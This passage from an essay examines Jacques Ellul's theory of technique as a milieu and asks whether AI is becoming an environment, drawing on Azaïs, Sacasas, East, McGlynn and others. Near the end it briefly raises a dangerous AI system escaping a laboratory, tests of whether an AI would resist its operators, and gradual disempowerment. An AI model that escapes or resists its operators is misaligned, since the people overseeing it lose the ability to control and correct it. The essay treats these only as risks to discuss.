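Some of the consequences drawn from the scheme are easier to test against evidence. Ellul drew one himself in *The New Demons* (1973 in French, 1975 in English), where he argues that modern people have not become secular. He argues that people hold sacred whatever most threatens and most protects them. Technique has driven the gods out of nature, but people can't live without the sacred, so they now treat technique itself as sacred. Fasching spells out the comparison with ancient polytheism. In this comparison, technology inspires the awe that nature once did, politics serves as ritual, and the mass media supply myths of prosperity.

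Wennemann (1991), in *Desacralization and the Disenchantment of the World*, contrasts Ellul's view with those of Weber, who thought that the modern world was losing its enchantment altogether, and the historian of religion Mircea Eliade, who described modern people as nonreligious. If they are right, the sacred should shrink as calculation spreads, and people should treat machines as ordinary means that they can replace without scandal when something better turns up. Ellul would instead expect technique to attract awe and taboos of its own.

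Ellul's prediction that the sacred would move to technique has some support. Vanderburg says that people who seriously challenge technique risk being treated like heretics. But people also sue drug companies and demonstrate against power stations, and hardly anyone calls it blasphemy. The return of traditional religion, which the literary critic and anthropologist René Girard mentioned when he called *The New Demons* "very prophetic", counts against Weber but doesn't show that the sacred has moved to technique. Wagenfuhr notices that Ellul defines the sacred in nearly the same terms as a milieu, as the condition of life and the gate of death. That definition risks making the argument circular, because the sacred would almost inevitably follow the milieu. Only separate signs of reverence, such as rituals or forbidden questions, can show that it has moved.

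The American sociologist Richard Stivers used Ellul's scheme to argue against Girard in *The Festival in Light of the Theory of the Three Milieus* (1993). In Girard's theory, people want things because others want them, which leads to rivalry and eventually to a war of all against all. The community restores peace by turning on a single victim and killing them. Sacrifice repeats that killing in a limited, controlled form. Girard believes this explains archaic religion everywhere, and he traces it to a murder at the origin of humanity.

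Stivers limits scapegoating to one period, when society was the milieu. *Richard Stivers, Technology as Magic (the Triumph of the Irrational)* (2019), a set of reading notes on his later book, explains that each milieu has its own pair of opposites. In nature, the opposites are life and death, and people renew life by eating, so the early festival is a feast. Good and evil become the opposites only in society, where ranks and conflicts multiply and people renew the group by driving out evil in the form of a scapegoat. In the technical milieu, the opposites are efficiency and inefficiency, and magic takes the form of advertising and management methods that imitate technology.

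Ellul's scheme can be tested here. If Stivers is right, the oldest festivals should centre on food and fertility with no guilty victim, and scapegoat rites should become common only with settled, unequal societies. Girard would expect a victim behind the early festivals too. Evidence from hunter-gatherers is relevant but not decisive, because recent bands may differ from prehistoric ones and because Girard holds that communities suppress the memory of what they did to the victim. Present-day evidence seems to fit Girard's view better. Scapegoating has not become secondary since 1945, and he thinks technology is making it more violent. Stivers could reply that older milieus persist, but then he would have to say how much scapegoating a technical milieu can contain before it counts against his view.

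He improves on Ellul in one respect, by treating the passage from society to technique as gradual, lasting from the late eighteenth century until after the Second World War. This makes his account less open to Mounier's complaint about chosen moments.

Wagenfuhr draws his evidence from language. Engineers and companies used to borrow words from society and nature for their inventions, such as "friends", "web" and "cloud". He thinks some of this borrowing has now reversed. People call their relationships a "network" and understand nature as an "ecosystem", and employers refer to staff as "capital" or a "human resource". If the technical sense of these words has become the literal one, then people now model everything else on technique, as one would expect if technique were their milieu.

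His examples are mixed. "Capital" comes from economics and "human resource" from management, so a Marxist or a Weberian could claim them at least as plausibly. An ecologist coined "ecosystem" in 1935, and software companies have since borrowed it for their products, which follows the older pattern of describing technique in terms taken from nature. Mechanical metaphors are also much older than the technical milieu, since philosophers were comparing the body and the state to clockwork in the seventeenth century. A rival explanation is that people borrow words from whatever is new and impressive. If so, such metaphors should have surged after the clock, the steam engine and the telegraph as well as after the computer, whereas Ellul's dates imply a lasting change of direction around the middle of the twentieth century. Researchers could test the two explanations by counting these metaphors in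 large collections of dated texts.

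## Whether AI is becoming an environment

### Ellul on computers

Ellul gave computers a larger part in his theory than any other machine. In *The Technological System*, he takes a comparison of old and new factories from Georges Seurat, who had written a book on technology transfer. In the old factory, machines stood in separate workshops with stocks of material between them, so a breakdown in one did not stop the others. In the new one, a single large machine carries out each stage, and material flows down the whole line without a pause. Such a line works only if information flows just as steadily, so Ellul calls the computer's presence inevitable. He compares the arrangement to a brain but adds that this is only a simile. The factory is not alive, and it cannot run without trained people who won't sabotage it or go on strike.

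Ellul makes a similar argument about technique as a whole, and Azaïs quotes the main passages in *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics* (2025). According to Ellul, technique became a system when computers joined its separate branches. He thought people had never done this work, so computers had not taken it from them. For example, no number of clerks could have checked every card payment in a country as it happened.

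Computers also give people something to adapt to, as a milieu must. Ellul said in the interviews that administrators reorganise their offices to imitate the computer. Bureaucracy was already suited to this, since the ideal administration he described runs like an engine, with each office as a component and each person as a part. He also thought people were coming to see the computer's picture of the world as truer than the world they live in. For example, someone wrongly listed as dead in a government database may be treated as dead.

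Ellul says much less about who wanted computers. Elwell points out that military needs in the Second World War drove their early development, especially the need for accurate artillery calculations. The US Department of Defense later built the network that became the internet so that universities and defence contractors could share information. Mitcham (2024), in *La Technique/Technology*, adds that, as far as he knows, engineering is missing from all of Ellul's work, although engineers produce new technology. If particular organisations and engineers joined the system together for their own reasons, they could perhaps have joined it differently, and the same goes for AI.

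### Tool or environment

Reviewing two recent volumes by and about Ellul in *Jacques Ellul : technologie ou liberté ?*, Caraco (2026) writes that AI fits Ellul's definition of the technical phenomenon perfectly. He has a good case, because engineers train a model by repeatedly adjusting it and keeping the changes that improve its score, which automates the comparison of means that Ellul described. But Ellul's definition of technique also covers activities as ordinary as shaving, so it takes a further argument to show that AI is part of people's surroundings and not just something they use.

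L. M. Sacasas ends "Your AI is not a tool", a post in his newsletter The Convivial Society, by urging readers to stop describing AI as "just a tool" that only needs to be used wisely. He says smartphones deform even vigilant and virtuous users, so careful use cannot be the whole answer.

Some of Sacasas's readers disagreed in the comments. One noted that he also recommends training oneself in perception and restraint, which would be pointless if the environment deformed disciplined people too. This reader wrote that nobody can escape an environment, but people can adapt to it well or badly, and adapting well sounds a lot like wise use. Another wants to keep calling AI a "tool" because the word counters myths about it, such as the idea that it is someone's friend. A third pointed out that "AI" covers both small programs that do one job on one computer and the chatbots that Sacasas seems to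 have in mind. This distinction removes much of the disagreement, because someone can use a transcription program as a tool and still live among hiring filters and news feeds that they never chose.

Azaïs makes the most detailed argument that AI is becoming an environment. Some AI works inside logistics or software systems, where hardly anyone notices it. Other programs imitate human faculties, for example in medical diagnosis, policing or recruitment, and language models such as ChatGPT look like a synthesis of all this research. Azaïs thinks AI is gradually coming to coincide with the whole digital system. He worries more that people will start to behave like machines and see themselves as bundles of tasks than that machines will replace them. In algorithmic trading, he says, programs produce the future more than they predict it, because their forecasts move the market. Traders then have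 to adapt to a market that consists partly of forecasts, which is a small example of an environment. It is less clear what AI adds if it coincides with a digital system that already existed. Azaïs answers that it adds an image of the human being as a technical function, but this is harder to check than the effect on prices.

Two theological readings put more weight on conversation. In *Société technicienne*, Vandenbroeck compares Ellul with the German-American theologian Paul Tillich, who thought that people who turn everything into things become things themselves, surrounded by objects they cannot communicate with. She suggests that this change in the self may be greatest when AI gives people the illusion that they can communicate with it. In *Being Human in the Technological Society*, a 2024 paper for the International Jacques Ellul Society, Forsberg counts AI and social media among the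 forces that weaken language, which is central to Ellul's idea of a human being.

None of these writers uses Ellul's succession of three milieus, and none calls AI a fourth. Forsberg speaks of a "technological milieu", but she contrasts it with the natural world and leaves out society, as Ellul did for most of his career. Vandenbroeck describes technique as an inescapable environment and relies mainly on Ellul's 1954 book. Omitting the social milieu weakens their case, because AI has little to do with how most people reach nature and more to do with how they reach employers, officials, news and one another, which Ellul assigned to the social milieu.

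On the other side, East (2026), in *You Don't Have to Use AI*, argues that anyone who would rather not use AI is free to decline. He does not mention Ellul. He argues against the claim that the AI revolution is inevitable, which reminds him of the communists who told C. S. Lewis to help the revolution along because it was bound to come. East thinks that the more disruptive a technology seems, the more slowly people should adopt it. His model is Bartleby, the clerk in Herman Melville's story who answers every order with "I would prefer not to".

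East is right that a forecast of universal adoption gives nobody a reason to adopt. He also admits that refusing has disadvantages, and Bartleby is an awkward model for refusal because he starves to death in prison. Ellul would reply as he did to people who said they could always switch off the television.

McGlynn's *AI and the Myth of the Machine* (2026) falls between the two sides. He relies on the American critic Lewis Mumford, who used "the myth of the machine" for the belief that better technology naturally improves human life. Those who believe this treat the benefits as part of the technology and the harms as accidents or misuse. Like Azaïs, McGlynn thinks the damage is already under way. But he ends with Mumford's promise that the gates of the "technocratic prison" will open as soon as people choose to walk out.

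The Future is Human's podcast episode *Technological Doom Is Already Here w/Conor McGlynn* discusses the Amish and Orthodox Jewish communities, which take up technology on their own terms. They show that people can withdraw from the technical milieu, but also what withdrawal requires. The Amish decide as a group, and can depend on their own neighbours, work and schools. In Ellul's terms, they have kept much of the social milieu. Most people who refuse AI do so alone. Mere Orthodoxy's *Life with the Machines* raises the same difficulty about the writer Paul Kingsnorth, who praises withdrawal from "the machine" but publishes on Substack. Few people could afford to buy land and live from it.

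### Dependence, danger and exit

Dependence, danger and difficulty of exit are the marks by which to judge whether AI is a milieu in Ellul's sense.

Judged by how much people depend on it, AI is not yet a milieu of its own. A week-long power cut would stop the water pumps and the tills for everyone. If every AI model went offline for a week, people who work with one daily would notice on the first morning, but most households would probably still get their water and food.

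However, people may depend on AI they never see, just as those who drink water from Ellul's desalination plants never operate them. Azaïs describes similarly hidden programs in logistics and finance. He gives no figures for how much would fail without them, so these uses are consistent with his claim but don't support it.

Use can also grow because institutions require it. The magazine Salmagundi reports that Ohio State University now requires its graduates to be "AI fluent", and that Skidmore College is urging its teachers to bring language models into their courses. An Ohio State student who shares East's opinion of AI will still have to learn to use it. This is the kind of adaptation Ellul had in mind, though here a university imposes it and can change its rules.

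As an example of danger, Forsberg describes fraudsters who copy a child's voice and phone the mother for money. A parent who has never used a chatbot can lose money this way, so the danger comes from the parent's surroundings rather than from using AI. Much of her other evidence is weaker. Abbreviations and emojis came in with texting, long before chatbots, and calling them the "complete breakdown" of the word is an exaggeration.

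She also quotes a warning Ellul wrote in the late 1980s. He said that computers could understand phrases about actions and a few well-defined concepts, and that people who constantly dealt with them would slowly reduce their own speech to that level. The technical premise no longer holds, because language models respond to jokes, metaphors and half-finished sentences, so people have much less need to simplify their speech for a machine. Vandenbroeck worries about an illusion of communication, in which people take the computer for someone to talk to. Her worry is almost the reverse of Ellul's and fits present systems better.

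Whether users can exit is harder to judge. Suppose a company has built its customer service around one AI model and then decides the model is a security risk. It has to find another, rewrite the programs that relied on the old one and test everything again, which could take a long time.

A long delay in changing AI suppliers would not be enough to make AI a milieu. Companies can also take years to replace an old payroll system, and payroll software is not considered a milieu. A company that changes suppliers also still uses AI, so a stricter test is whether it could do the same work without any.

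Local politics offers some evidence that people can still direct AI. Columbia Journalism Review reports that American communities have fought data centres vigorously enough to shake up the midterm elections. This counts against the view that politics has become secondary. It is easier to reconcile with Ellul's own position than with that of some of his followers. He wrote in *The Technological System* that a technology will fail without the necessary economic, political and intellectual conditions, and local opposition can remove one of them.

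But these fights are over buildings, and a town can turn away a data centre and still use chatbots that run on computers in another state. If enough places refused data centres, AI would become scarcer or more expensive, which would indirectly affect its use. Otherwise, opponents can influence where data centres are built, but keeping one out doesn't mean a town does without AI.

Workplaces offer more direct evidence about use. Columbia Journalism Review also reports that newsroom employees whose managers had ordered them to use AI have started to organise, and that some have forced executives to roll the policies back. East recommends that individuals decline to use AI, whereas the employees who won these reversals changed the rule for everybody in their newsroom. Fast Company's *Why avoiding AI is not a viable solution* (2025) argues that cutting down on one's own use has some value but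 won't bring structural change, and that most people will be unable to opt out at the current rate. Elwell makes this point about technique in general and regards social movements as the only force that could alter its course, though he concedes that they need offices, publicity and computers of their own.

The evidence suggests that AI is becoming part of the technical milieu and that some students and employees already find it hard to avoid. It does not yet support the claim that AI is an environment in its own right, on which most people's lives depend.

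### Why a milieu needs no aims

Public alarm about AI often concerns a different possibility, that an AI system will pursue some aim of its own and nobody will be able to stop it. The open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might outsmart and replace them.

A milieu has no aims, but people must still adapt to it, as they must carry water in a desert. The same is true of Ellul's technical milieu. In *The Technological System*, he locates the independent movement of technique in its unplanned growth, not in an "uprising of the robots". Azaïs compares this kind of autonomy to a moving train that is difficult to stop.

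Suppose employers use AI to sort job applications because they receive too many to read. Applicants then use AI to write more applications, and employers need better filters. Someone who writes a single careful letter by hand may never reach a human reader, and no employer can fix this alone, because the applications would keep coming. Perfect control over each AI system would not help either, because every program already does what its owner wants.

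Conversely, a dangerous system could escape from a laboratory in a country where hardly anyone used AI. To prevent that, its developers would need to know how the system behaves, and Ellul's theory would not help them find out.

Azaïs goes further and calls the fear of rebellious machines a myth that hides the real danger. He builds on Ellul's observation that frightening science fiction makes people find actual technology reassuring, because it looks nothing like the stories. That may well happen, but it does not make the fear false. Researchers can run tests to investigate whether an AI system would resist its operators. Azaïs also mocks *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, as trying to build something all-powerful and then cover it with rules. This is a fair criticism of a company that builds systems it does not understand, but it is not a reason to stop trying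 to understand them.

One worry also seems unlikely to displace the other. McGlynn borrows the phrase "gradual disempowerment" from AI safety research, where it describes people gradually losing influence as AI takes over more of what society needs them for. He uses it against Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who spoke of getting humanity through the "eye of the needle" to a promised land of AI. Schmidt imagines a single dangerous passage, but McGlynn sees the harm as a process that has already begun.

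The two dangers can also make each other worse. A hospital or bank would switch off a misbehaving AI system it could do without. But if it had dismissed the staff who used to do the work, it would hesitate, and might leave the system running while it looked for a replacement.
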